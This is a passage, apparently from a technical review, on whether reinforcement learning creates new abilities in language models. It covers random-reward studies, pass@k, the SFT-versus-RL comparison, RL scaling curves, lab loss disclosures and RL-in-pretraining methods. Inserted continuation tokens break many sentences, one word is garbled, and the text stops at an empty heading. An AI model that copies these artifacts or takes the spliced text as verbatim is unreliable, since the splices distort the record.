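| Nothing in particular, since rewards were random | 21.4 |
| Putting the answer in the right format | 13.8 |

The same treatment did little or nothing for most models from other families, such as Meta's Llama and the Allen Institute's OLMo. Shao and colleagues trace much of the effect to a tendency specific to the Qwen model, which often works through a problem by writing computer code that it can't run. Its answers are more accurate when it writes code. RL increased the share of answers that used code from 65 percent to over 90 percent, even with useless rewards.

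Random rewards can change a model's behavior in a consistent direction because the training algorithm limits how far a single update can change a probability. This limit affects likely and unlikely responses differently, and the net effect is to strengthen the model's existing tendencies, which happened to be useful in this model.

Memorization may also contribute. Wu and colleagues found later in 2025 that Qwen2.5 models could often complete MATH-500 problems word for word when given only the beginning, which suggests that the problems were in their pretraining data. On newly generated arithmetic problems, the models improved steadily only when the rewards were correct.

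These results weaken studies that rely on Qwen2.5 and older mathematics tests, whether or not those studies conclude that reinforcement learning adds new abilities. A jump in pass@1 may reflect a change in how the model answers or better recall, and a base model's high pass@k may reflect problems it has seen before. The results don't show that rewards never matter, since correct rewards still did best and random ones could not have produced the gains on logic puzzles that the starting model never solved.

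### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Pass@k measures how many problems a model can solve, but not whether what it learned still works when the task changes. Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*. They gave a model with 11 billion weights some supervised fine-tuning so that it would follow the required format, then trained one copy further by imitation and another by RL.

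In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. During training, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10, but in the test they counted as 11, 12 and 13. In the other task, it followed directions through city streets, with compass directions such as "north" in training and "left" and "right" in the test. These are the results for the text versions of the tasks under the changed rules.

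| Task | Before further training | After RL | After more imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game | 11.5% | 15.0% | 3.4% |
| Navigation | 80.8% | 91.8% | 1.3% |

Imitation made the model better at the original tasks but nearly useless when the rules changed, whereas RL improved it under both sets of rules. One likely reason is that RL trains a model on its own responses, so the model stays closer to what it could already do. RL still needed initial fine-tuning by imitation, because without it the model did not follow instructions well enough for RL to work.

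The demonstrations in this experiment were narrow, however, and imitation can do much better with a good teacher. When DeepSeek's developers trained Qwen2.5-32B with more than 10,000 steps of RL, it scored 47.0 percent on AIME 2024. When they instead fine-tuned it on about 800,000 examples produced with DeepSeek-R1, it scored 72.6 percent. Yue and colleagues found that a smaller model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output also beat its base model at every k they tested, so learning to predict that output had broadened its abilities where RL had not. Imitation took fewer resources to spread this reasoning ability, but DeepSeek had first used RL to develop it in the teacher.

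### What sets the ceiling

Most of these experiments used modest amounts of computing power, so a model that seems to have reached its limit may only have had too little training or a poor method. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues studied this in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which introduced a training recipe called ScaleRL. They used more than 400,000 hours of processor time and found that the success rate on new problems follows an S-shaped curve:

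R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the computing power used for RL, R₀ is the success rate at the start, and A is the ceiling the curve approaches. C_mid is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and B sets how steeply the curve rises.

Suppose a model starts at 20 percent and has a ceiling of 60 percent, with C_mid at 1,000 processor-hours and B at 1. It reaches 40 percent after 1,000 hours, 56.4 percent after 10,000 and 59.6 percent after 100,000, so the last 90,000 hours add about 3 points. Pretraining loss, by contrast, falls by a steady proportion with each tenfold increase in computing power, over many such increases.

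Khatri and colleagues could predict the result of a 100,000-hour run from its early part. They also found that some choices change the ceiling, while others mainly change how quickly a model approaches it. The ceiling depended on the size of the model, the permitted length of its responses, the number of attempts in each update, the form of the training objective and numerical precision. More exact arithmetic in the network's final layer raised the ceiling of a model with 8 billion weights from 52 to 61 percent. How the loss was averaged over tokens and which problems were repeated mostly affected speed.

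A plateau is therefore poor evidence that a model has reached the limit of what its pretraining allows, because a better RL recipe may raise the plateau. But the curve doesn't show whether RL creates new abilities, because it tracks the average success rate rather than pass@k. A model could reach a higher plateau just by becoming more reliable on problems it already solved occasionally.

### Evidence from 2026

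Studies from 2026 have shifted the debate from whether RL can extend a model's abilities to when it does. *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026) finds that the effect of RL depends on the order of training. When models had already been trained on solutions to the same questions, RL only made them more reliable, but it raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint.

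There is much less evidence on larger models. *What Broke & Why* (2026) compares Qwen3-14B with an RL-trained version and claims decisive evidence that RL does not expand a model's abilities. The trained model scored 2.1 percentage points higher than the base model at pass@1 and about 4.8 points higher from pass@4 to pass@16, but the base model was ahead at pass@64. The test had only 30 problems, so a 4.8-point difference amounts to fewer than two problems. The result fits the earlier pattern but is only weak evidence for it.

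*KARL* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion with a much larger model, GLM 4.5 Air (106 billion weights). It used RL to train the model to search for information over many steps, the kind of interaction that Yue and colleagues had suggested RL might need in order to go beyond the base model. After three rounds of RL, one attempt by the trained model scored as well as the best of eight by the original, and the best of two by the trained model beat the best of 16 by the original.

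That comparison is weaker evidence of new abilities than it seems. A system that ran the original model eight times and always kept the best result would match eight of the original's attempts with one of its own, and 16 with two, without having learned anything new. The trained model did slightly better than that, and its developers also report that combining several of its attempts takes it past the original model's highest performance. To distinguish new abilities from greater reliability, they would need to give the original model hundreds of attempts at each question, which takes a lot of computation when each attempt is a long search.

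## Laboratory records of where recent progress came from

Few people outside the companies that train leading models can use their base models, so independent researchers can rarely compare such models before and after RL. For the largest models, the best evidence therefore comes from the companies' own training records. In November 2026 OpenAI published how well 13 of its base models predict unseen text, going back to GPT-3.5. Anthropic published a similar series in December. Comparing these figures with test scores shows that prediction and ability have not always improved together.

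### OpenAI's loss figures

OpenAI measures loss on a fixed sample of its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. Pachocki, writing for OpenAI, connects particular losses with particular abilities. The table adds the perplexity and the typical (geometric mean) probability that the model gave to the correct token.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the correct token | Ability |
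|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| The model behind OpenAI's 2026 mathematics results | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% | Solving open problems |

Small differences per token compound over a long text. The last two models differ by 0.15 per token, which adds up to 15 over 100 tokens of code, so the later model gives the actual text a probability about 3.3 million (e^15) times as high.

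GPT-4 best illustrates Pachocki's view that RL brings out abilities that prediction created. It could already make good use of written reasoning, which is why OpenAI then developed that ability with RL. DeepSeek's early trials also fit this view, since the same kind of RL did little for its smaller base models.

The link between loss and particular abilities is weaker evidence. Pachocki says that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss, so they were matched afterwards. Anything else that grew over the same four years, including the amount of RL, would match the abilities about as well. The blogger thezvi makes this objection about mathematics in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*: the lower loss need not have caused the new results that arrived with it. Pachocki also expects further transformative abilities at a loss of about 0.68 to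 0.70 but doesn't say what they will be, and a forecast that named them would be a much better test of the theory.

A low loss also doesn't mean that what a model writes is true. Google DeepMind researchers raised this point, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. For example, if many programmers make the same mistake, a model lowers its loss by predicting that mistake.

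### Similar losses and different abilities

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied for the company in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the RL that follows, then compares the losses of several models with their scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one number. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports the results, and the Chinese news article *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* (IT之家) gives the loss for each OpenAI model.

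| OpenAI model | Loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

Between GPT-4o and o3 the loss hardly changed, but the score rose by 22 points. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, puts the recent trend among Anthropic's models at 29 points a year on this index. At that pace, 22 points takes about nine months. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, credits much of the gain to RL. Some of the gain came from the extra computing power that o1 and o3 use to write out their reasoning, although RL taught them to use it well.

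GPT-4.5 was a much larger model than GPT-4o, without o1's training in long reasoning. Its loss was 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score was 10 points higher. Better prediction therefore seems to have helped, but less than the change from GPT-4o to o3 did. The comparison is rough because other parts of GPT-4.5's post-training may also have improved.

The same pattern appears in three versions of Claude Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model. Versions 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 have almost the same loss but score 130, 133 and 140, which suggests that the gain came from post-training. A larger base model may also have contributed indirectly. In December 2024, Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* recounted a claim by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic had trained a larger model, Claude 3.5 Opus, kept it for internal use, and used it to write training data for Sonnet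 and help judge Sonnet's answers. If so, some of what Sonnet gained in post-training came from the pretraining of another model, and Sonnet's own loss would not reflect it.

Kaplan concludes that loss gives a lower bound on a model's capabilities but no upper bound. This is a serious problem for a proposal to limit AI development by loss, because a limit between 0.876 and 0.902 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3. It is less of a problem for Pachocki's theory of where abilities come from, since someone who thinks RL brings out hidden abilities would expect this result. Like pass@1, a capability score doesn't show whether an ability is new or has become reliable, and neither company has published pass@k results for these base models.

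Comparisons between companies are harder still, because Anthropic and OpenAI measure loss on different texts and in different units, so only the shapes of their curves can be compared. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI division, suggests reporting bits per byte, the information needed to encode a text divided by its length in bytes. This would give the companies a common unit, but they would still have to agree on a text. Suppose one model has a loss of 0.9 nats per token with tokens that average four bytes, and another has a loss of 1.125 nats per token with tokens that average five. Both need about 0.32 bits per byte, so they predict equally well.

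Microsoft avoided both problems for one model because it has access to OpenAI's test data and uses the same tokens. Its MAI-2 base model has a loss of 0.819, close to that of the base model for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Because the losses are nearly equal, later training would be the most likely reason for any large difference in ability between the finished models.

### The sudden fall in 2026

The pretraining loss of OpenAI's models fell slowly for years and then quickly. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) of METR, an independent AI evaluator, fitted two connected straight lines to the loss figures, leaving out an unreleased model. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year from February 2026, roughly seven times faster. At the earlier rate, a fall from 0.91 to 0.76 would have taken almost seven years.

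Computing power alone would normally produce the opposite pattern, because each increase brings a smaller reduction in loss. Suppose every tenfold increase removes a tenth of the gap between the current loss and the lowest possible loss. If the lowest possible loss is 0, going from 0.91 to 0.76 takes about 50 times more computing power. If it is 0.5, the same improvement takes about 21,000 times more. OpenAI does not know the lowest possible loss, so the curve can't be used to work out how much of the fall came from larger training runs and how much from better methods or data.

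Pachocki attributes the fall mostly to long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent to automation, though AI has contributed meaningfully to the design of the most recent models. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues more specifically that two years of delayed progress arrived at once. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining during that time. Then, around March 2026, it completed a model code-named Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as the result of two years of research. GPT-6.2 followed five or six months later. By outside estimates, the largest training runs take three to four months, so OpenAI had time to fix its problems, apply the accumulated research and then use computing power that was already available.

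Reports from the time support the first part of this account. Understanding AI's article describes how OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were disappointed by large training runs in 2024. OpenAI's Orion, one of the resulting models, improved on GPT-4 far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3.

The loss figures also fit gw's explanation. GPT-4 came out a few months after ChatGPT, with a loss about 0.08 below that of GPT-3.5. Almost three years later, GPT-5.2 was still close to GPT-4. METR's slow line therefore averages a rapid improvement and a long period of little change. A single line from GPT-3.5 to the model at 0.76 would fall by about 0.06 a year, which makes the recent pace look less extraordinary. If gw is right, part of the fall is a one-time recovery, and progress should slow when OpenAI has used up the backlog. The evidence so far covers less than a year, which is too short to tell whether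 that will happen.

Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artifact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but considers it possible, since OpenAI acknowledges that the test sample is small. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens. If the new system needed 5 percent fewer tokens for the same code, a model that predicted the code equally well would have a loss of 0.96 instead of 0.91, so the graph could hide a real improvement of about 5 percent.

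That mistake would make the standstill after GPT-4 look worse than it was. It would not by itself produce a fall in 2026, because the change came two years earlier. Microsoft's result is also some evidence that the fall isn't just an artifact of OpenAI's training data, although the two companies have worked together closely. The fall is probably real, but its size is much less certain than a sevenfold figure suggests.

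### Faster progress since 2024

While loss was at a standstill, AI systems improved faster than before. Epoch AI found that the best score on its capabilities index began to grow 90 percent faster in April 2024. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete 50 percent of the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. It began to grow 40 percent faster in October 2024. Both changes came roughly when companies introduced reasoning models and put more effort into RL.

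OpenAI released a preview of o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024, five months after the estimated change in the index, so either the estimate is imprecise or something else had already started to speed up progress. Epoch AI also notes that, within a few months of each other, developers started using more RL, and models began to write out their reasoning and use more computing power to answer. We can't tell from the timing alone which of these changes mattered most.

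One of Epoch's measures, WeirdML V2, offers a better clue. A model has five attempts to submit working code for an unusual machine-learning task, without outside tools. Progress on it followed a straight line, with no acceleration. Epoch suggests that recent RL had not focused on tasks with such tight restrictions. If that is correct, RL improved the kinds of work that developers trained for and did much less elsewhere, as Ord expected. An improvement in general ability from better prediction should have appeared on WeirdML as well. However, this is only one benchmark, and Epoch's explanation is tentative.

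OpenAI's base models hardly became better at prediction between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its finished models improved a great deal. thezvi concludes that OpenAI's progress from 2023 to late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and reasoning, with GPT-4.5 as the exception. This is strong evidence that a company can improve its models for years without lowering their prediction loss much, but it understates what pretraining contributed. GPT-4o predicted text about as well as GPT-4 and cost less to run. Making a model cheaper at the same loss is also an advance in pretraining, and it lets a developer afford more RL attempts.

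After METR published an assessment of Anthropic in November 2026, nostalgebraist separated the index by company in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a discussion thread that began in 2024. The 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models kept to their earlier trend until late 2025, when their rate of improvement also roughly doubled. nostalgebraist asks whether both companies went through the same change, the arrival of large-scale RL for reasoning, at different times. If so, Anthropic got the same benefit later, and the AI industry has not sped up twice.

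According to thezvi's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR found that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR thinks more than half of the acceleration is probably due to AI systems helping with the research. This doesn't show which stage of training the research improved, since AI systems could have helped by writing better RL tasks or by finding a better pretraining method.

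The shape of Anthropic's curve might be a clue to the cause. A single jump when the company introduced Mythos, its largest family of models, would naturally be explained by a bigger base model. A lasting increase in the slope would better fit a continuing process, such as growing RL or growing help from AI. thezvi reports that the public models alone can be read as a single jump, but that the unreleased ones make this hard to defend. dprkay found that a jump followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one also matches the data quite well. There are too few models to tell which combination is right.

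### Spending on RL and what it buys

The share of computing power that goes into RL has grown quickly, though only a few developers have disclosed it. DeepSeek used about 147,000 processor-hours to turn its V3 base model into R1, between 5 and 6 percent of the roughly 2.7 million used for pretraining. By the end of 2025, it reported that post-training for its V3.2 model had used more than 10 percent as much computing power as pretraining. When xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025, it presented the model's RL as using about as much computing power as its pretraining.

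These shares of computing power are a poor guide to how much each stage contributes. A stage that used a few percent of DeepSeek's computing power greatly improved the base model's mathematics, but it could work only because it followed a stage that used far more.

The relative costs of pretraining and RL matter more for what happens next. Suppose pretraining costs 100 units and RL costs 1. Multiplying the RL by ten raises the total from 101 to 110. A second tenfold increase raises it to 200, and a third raises it to 1,100. A company can scale up RL cheaply until its cost approaches that of pretraining, but after that each tenfold increase raises the total several-fold.

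This is why Ord's 2025 estimate of how poorly RL scales would be discouraging if it held. For a company already spending equal amounts on RL and pretraining, the 10,000-fold increase in RL he described would multiply the total cost by about 5,000. On that view, the rapid gains of the first reasoning models came from an increase in RL that nobody can repeat.

Later events give Ord's estimate mixed support. Progress continued in 2026, and at least at Anthropic it did not depend on enormous increases in computing power. According to Faisal, the company disclosed that it trained most of the Claude models it released that year with fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations, far fewer than outsiders had assumed. Epoch AI has estimated that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25.

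Better methods therefore mattered a great deal, and Ord's estimate does not include them. It covers only the gains from adding computing power to a particular kind of RL on particular models. The ScaleRL experiments showed that changing the method can raise the level at which RL stops helping, and a stronger base model can do so too. OpenAI's largest recorded improvement in pretraining came soon after the first big gains from RL. This return to pretraining is consistent with Ord's estimate but does not confirm it, because a company would be expected to put more into pretraining either if RL was becoming expensive to scale or if it had just solved its problems with pretraining.

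### What the mathematical proofs add

OpenAI's results in mathematics are the most impressive evidence in Pachocki's post. The company had tested its models on open problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to a model with a loss of about 0.76, the new model began solving, one after another, questthat mathematicians had worked on for years. Pachocki does not name the model, but gw infers from the labels on OpenAI's chart that GPT-6.2, or an internal model with the same pretraining, solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow.

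The sequence of events somewhat favors prediction as the source of the progress. OpenAI already had reasoning models trained with RL when it started these tests, but comparable results came only with a better base model. However, Pachocki describes the new model only by its loss and does not explain how its RL differed from earlier models' RL. If OpenAI also gave it more RL, better mathematical tasks or more time to think, any of these could have made the difference. The loss was also measured on code, so it is only an indirect measure of how well the model predicts mathematics.

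The proofs are better evidence on whether human data limits what a model can discover. A new theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already accept, but nobody had worked out how. A system that learned first from human writing has now found such proofs repeatedly, so starting with human data does not confine a model to what people already know. This counts against the strongest form of Sutton's view, that language models are the wrong place to start.

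This evidence does not contradict Silver and Sutton's narrower claim that imitation alone is not enough, because OpenAI's reasoning models also learn from their own attempts in RL. Sutton's distinction between mathematics and the physical world also still holds, since a proof needs no new observations but a new drug or material has to be tested.

OpenAI could find out how much RL contributed to a proof by giving the base model the same problem many times and checking every attempt by computer, but this could take too much compute to be practical. If one attempt in a million succeeded and each attempt used 100,000 tokens, the first success would take about 100 billion tokens on average.

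### Two changes at once

A company's records include only the models it decided to build. Measuring the effect of one training stage, pretraining or RL, requires changing that stage while keeping the other the same. The GPT-4o, o1 and o3 series comes close because the base models were so similar. Most new releases since early 2026 have combined a better base model with newer RL, so the records lack the combinations of old and new stages needed to separate the two effects. Suppose these were the capability scores for an old and a new version of each stage.

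| | Old RL | New RL |
|---|---|---|
| Old base model | 100 | 120 |
| New base model | 110 | 150 |

The full upgrade raises the score by 50 points, from 100 to 150. If the developer changes the base model first, pretraining appears to add 10 points and RL 40. If the developer changes the RL first, RL appears to add 20 points and pretraining 30. Neither order is more correct, because 20 of the 50 points appear only when both improvements are present. Real training probably works this way, since a better base model succeeds more often and so gives RL more to reinforce. Published records usually contain only the scores before and after the full upgrade.

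More statistics on the same releases would not fill in the table. Epoch AI, for example, combines its index with estimates of training compute to divide progress between more computing power and better software, but software here includes both pretraining and RL methods. Loss does not isolate the effect of pretraining either, because base models may learn partly from text that RL-trained models wrote.

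The companies have more detailed records than they publish. Anthropic has started to share three measurements, including its allocation of computing power, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. For its assessment between August and October 2026, METR also saw internal figures on pretraining, RL, and the training compute used in each area. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's evaluators found most informative, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to combine it.

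## Experiments that put reinforcement learning into pretraining

Developers normally finish pretraining before they start RL. Some researchers want to merge the two, so that a model earns rewards while it learns from ordinary text. Earlier work instead turned RL into a prediction problem.

### Reinforcement learning as sequence prediction

In 2021 Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced the Decision Transformer, which learns to act from recordings of other agents. They wrote each recording as a repeating sequence of the reward still to come, what the agent saw, and what it did. If the agent earned 10 points in a game, the sequence starts with 10, and the number falls to 7 once the agent has earned 3 of them. A Transformer learned to predict each action from everything before it. To make it play well, the researchers started the sequence with a high number, and the model continued with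 the actions that usually follow such a number. It did about as well as the leading methods for learning from fixed recordings, without using a value function or a policy gradient.

This approach can fail when high scores depend on luck. Suppose the recorded agents could take a sure 5 points or gamble on a one-in-ten chance of 10 points. Every recording that earned 10 points contains the gamble, so a model asked for 10 points always gambles, and it earns 1 point on average. Paster, McIlraith and Ba described this problem in 2022. Training only on recordings also gives the model no data on the results of its own actions, and researchers soon built a version that collects new experience as well.

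For Gato (2022), DeepMind converted text, images, button presses and robot-arm movements into tokens, and trained a single Transformer with about 1.2 billion weights to predict sequences of them from 604 tasks. Gato could caption images, chat, play Atari games and stack blocks, and it reached at least half of an expert's score on more than 450 of the tasks. Most of its training data for games and simulated robots came from specialist agents trained by RL. Gato therefore copied skills that other agents had already learned, much as smaller language models later learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output.

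In 2023, DeepMind built RoboCat, a robot controller based on Gato. Writing actions as tokens is now common in robotics, and language-model developers do something similar when they include records of agents at work in midtraining data. But sequence prediction did not replace RL, and later reasoning models learned from the results of their own attempts.

### A reward for guessing the next token

*Reinforcement Pre-Training* (Dong, Dong and colleagues, 2025), from Microsoft Research and two Chinese universities, proposed using RL on the pretraining task itself, next-token prediction. The paper refers to LeCun's cake analogy, in which RL is the cherry on top, and describes its aim as baking cherries into the cake. With this method, any text can supply rewards, because the model's prediction can be checked against the actual next token.

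Their method works as follows.

1. Take a passage and cut it off before a token that is hard to predict.
2. Have the model write out its reasoning and then a guess, eight times.
3. Give a reward of 1 to each guess that matches how the text really continues, and 0 to the others.
4. Raise the probability of the attempts that did better than the group's average.

Dong and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model that had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1. The training text came from 4,428 competition mathematics problems and their solutions. A small model selected the tokens worth reasoning about by measuring its own uncertainty at each position. The researchers tested the trained model on 200 other samples and sorted the tokens by difficulty, leaving out those that the original model could easily predict.

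| Share of tokens predicted correctly | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, answering at once | 41.6% | 29.5% | 20.4% |
| Original model, reasoning first | 3.3% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| After Reinforcement Pre-Training, reasoning first | 45.1% | 33.6% | 23.8% |

Most of the improvement from the second row to the last is accuracy that the original model had lost by reasoning before it answered. That model could reason about problems but was terrible at reasoning about how a text continues. Compared with answering at once, the trained model gained 3 to 4 percentage points, and it wrote a long passage of reasoning for each token. The gain made it about as accurate as a similar model with 32 billion weights that answered at once.

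The method takes a lot of compute. The main run had 1,000 steps with 256 positions in each. The model wrote at least two million attempts, of up to 8,192 tokens each, to learn from about 256,000 tokens of text. The small model in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* trained on about eight times as much text in a single step of ordinary pretraining.

Dong and colleagues also tested whether this training helps with later RL. On 200 reasoning questions, the original model scored 51.2 percent and the new one 56.3 percent, a difference of about ten questions. After RLVR on another 256 questions, they scored 52.7 and 58.3 percent. A third copy, given further ordinary next-token training on the same mathematics texts, fell to 10.7 percent and recovered only to 13.0 percent after RLVR. This copy is a weak baseline, because the extra training evidently damaged the model's existing reasoning skills.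 Ordinary RLVR on the same competition problems would be a harder test, since it would show whether rewarding every difficult token works better than rewarding the final answer.

*From P(y|x) to P(y)* (2026) raises another objection, that a text can usually continue in several valid ways. Suppose the next word is "blue" 40 percent of the time, "green" 35 percent and "clear" 25 percent. The loss in ordinary pretraining is lowest when the model predicts exactly those probabilities. Dong and colleagues instead rewarded correct guesses, with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. The best policy is then to say "blue" every time, so the model learns which word is most likely but not how likely the others are.

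### A reward for useful thoughts

Nvidia's method, RLP, avoids this problem by rewarding the reasoning for its effect on the model's probabilities. Hatamizadeh, Akter and colleagues (2025), in *RLP*, have the model write a thought before a token of ordinary text and then calculate

r = log p(x | text so far, thought) − log q(x | text so far)

Here x is the actual next token, p is the probability the model gives it after the thought, and q is the probability a slightly older, averaged copy of the model gives it without the thought. If the thought raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.40, the reward is ln 4, or about 1.39. If it lowers the probability to 0.05, the reward is ln 0.5, or about −0.69. Under Dong and colleagues' rule, the first thought would earn 1 if the model guessed the token correctly and 0 if it didn't.

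The reward equals the reduction in next-token loss. In the first case, the loss falls from 2.30 to 0.92, so the reward is 1.38. The average reward is highest when thoughts bring the model's probabilities close to the true ones. Because the model writes each thought before seeing the answer, it loses reward when a thought confidently names the wrong word.

For each chosen token, the model writes 16 thoughts. RLP bases their rewards on prediction and uses RL to favor the thoughts with higher rewards than the others. The reward changes only the probabilities of the tokens in the thoughts, and the objective has no ordinary next-token loss.

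Hatamizadeh and colleagues tested RLP on Qwen3-1.7B-Base and on a 12-billion-parameter Nvidia model. They then gave every version the same supervised fine-tuning and RLVR. The scores are averages over mathematics and science benchmarks.

| Model and pretraining | Before post-training | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B, no extra training | 30.3% | 39.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B, more ordinary prediction | 30.9% | 39.9% |
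| Qwen3-1.7B, RLP | 36.0% | 42.5% |
| Nvidia 12B, ordinary prediction | 42.8% | 65.3% |
| Nvidia 12B, RLP | 61.3% | 68.1% |

The RLP paper describes the gains as compounding with post-training, but the lead over ordinary prediction shrinks, from 5.2 percentage points to 2.6 for the small model and from 18.5 to 2.8 for the larger one. Post-training would probably have taught the models much of what RLP did, such as working through a problem before answering. The remaining lead is still evidence of a benefit, although the RLP models had received more RL in total.

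RLP uses more computing power than ordinary prediction on the same amount of text, because it also has to generate the thoughts. To match the computing power that RLP used on 170 million tokens, Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained another copy of the small model by ordinary prediction on 6 billion. On a slightly different set of tests, the copy scored 38.0 percent and the RLP model 43.4. The comparison favored the copy, because it counted generating a token as equal to training on one, when generating takes about a third of the arithmetic. This is the best evidence that RLP makes better use of computing power than more prediction does. But the models were tested before post-training, when RLP's lead is largest.

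RLP also outscored Reinforcement Pre-Training in Nvidia's own comparison on the small model, 43.4 percent to 41.7 percent with the same text and 42.9 percent to 35.7 percent with the same computing power.

### What it would cost to reward every token

With 16 thoughts of up to 2,048 tokens each, RLP may generate 32,768 tokens to learn from a single token. Doing this for all 15.1 trillion tokens in the K2 flagship's pretraining would take far more compute than any developer has. Hatamizadeh and colleagues reduce the compute by applying RLP to one random token per document. A training step then takes 2.25 times as long as an ordinary one.

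Training with short thoughts made the small model worse. Its average score fell from 34.0 percent before RLP to 11.5 percent after training with thoughts of at most 64 tokens. RLP helped only when the limit reached 1,024 tokens. *LoopRPT* (2026) applies RL to a kind of model that refines its prediction by passing its internal state through the same layers several times, which could make written thoughts unnecessary.

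Predicting larger pieces of text is another way to save computation. In *Reinforcement Learning on Pre-Training Data* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025), researchers at the Chinese company Tencent and their collaborators have the model predict a whole sentence, and a second model decides whether the prediction means the same as the original. The model can therefore be rewarded for a prediction worded differently from the original, but a sensible sentence with another meaning still gets no reward.

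Their results include the comparison with RLVR that Reinforcement Pre-Training lacks. They used a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights and gave it some supervised fine-tuning first.

| Training after fine-tuning | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.6% | 21.9% |
| RL on ordinary text | 27.2% | 27.2% |
| RLVR | 27.6% | 27.7% |
| RL on ordinary text, then RLVR | 29.9% | 29.0% |

RL on text did almost as well as RLVR without depending mainly on problems with checkable answers, although its training data included some selected mathematics questions. Combining the two methods scored only 1 or 2 points higher than RLVR alone, and the combined model had more training. The benefit is therefore small for a developer with plenty of checkable problems. RL on text could be more useful in fields such as law or history, which have a lot of text but few answers that a program can check.

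### How early reinforcement learning can start

All these models had already learned from enormous amounts of text, so "pretraining" in the names of these methods means a late phase of it. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, had seen more than 30 trillion tokens before Nvidia applied RLP. Hatamizadeh and colleagues also applied RLP to a version of their 12-billion-weight model that had seen only 4 trillion tokens. Its mathematics average rose from 21.9 to 50.1 percent, but one of its science averages rose only from 8.5 to 10.1 percent. RLP improved mathematical reasoning early but could not make up for the science the model had not yet learned.

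*RL Excursions during Pre-Training* applied RL at a much earlier stage. Its researchers pretrained a 1-billion-weight model on 50 billion tokens, a fifth of them mathematics, and applied RLVR to copies saved along the way. After only 4 billion tokens, RL raised the model's success rate on grade-school problems from about 2 to 18 percent, although some runs at that stage failed to improve at all, depending on the random seed. From 10 billion tokens onward, RL alone matched the usual fine-tuning followed by RL.

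Starting with RL worked less well on harder competition problems. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematics and reasoning to pretraining made RL much more effective. A model four times larger gained no more from RL than the small one did.

The same researchers also merged the two kinds of training. At each step, they calculated one update from worked solutions and another from rewarded attempts, then applied the average. This gave the best pass@32 at every stage of pretraining among the methods that used one worked solution per problem. It also preserved the model's general abilities, which fine-tuning alone reduced by 4 to 8 points. This method is the simplest of the attempts to combine the two, and it needs no new kind of reward.

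There may be little reason to start RL early in pretraining, however. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) describes models of 5 million to 1 billion weights that learned from human chess games, then from written reasoning, and finally by RL on chess puzzles. The pretraining loss predicted how well a model would do after a given amount of RL. Models with more pretraining also improved faster during RL, and a 1-billion-weight mathematics model showed the same pattern. A model thus gains more from each RL attempt late in pretraining than early, so a developer needs some other reason to start early.

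### Small models and unequal comparisons

| Experiment | Largest model | Training before the new method | Computing power equal to that of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | 14 billion weights | Pretraining, then imitation of DeepSeek-R1 | No |
| Hatamizadeh and colleagues | 14 billion | Pretraining on at least 4 trillion tokens | In one test, before post-training |
| Li and colleagues | 8 billion | Pretraining, then fine-tuning | No |
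| *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* | 4 billion | Pretraining on at least 4 billion tokens | No, each run continued until it stopped improving |

The K2 flagship is more than 25 times as large as any of these models, and its developers pretrained and midtrained it using only ordinary prediction. The leading companies don't disclose enough about their training for outsiders to tell whether any of them uses these methods. The methods' success at 14 billion weights is encouraging, but they may not be worth the extra computation in a much larger model, which may already predict difficult tokens well without writing out any reasoning first.

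### A proposal to learn reasoning before language

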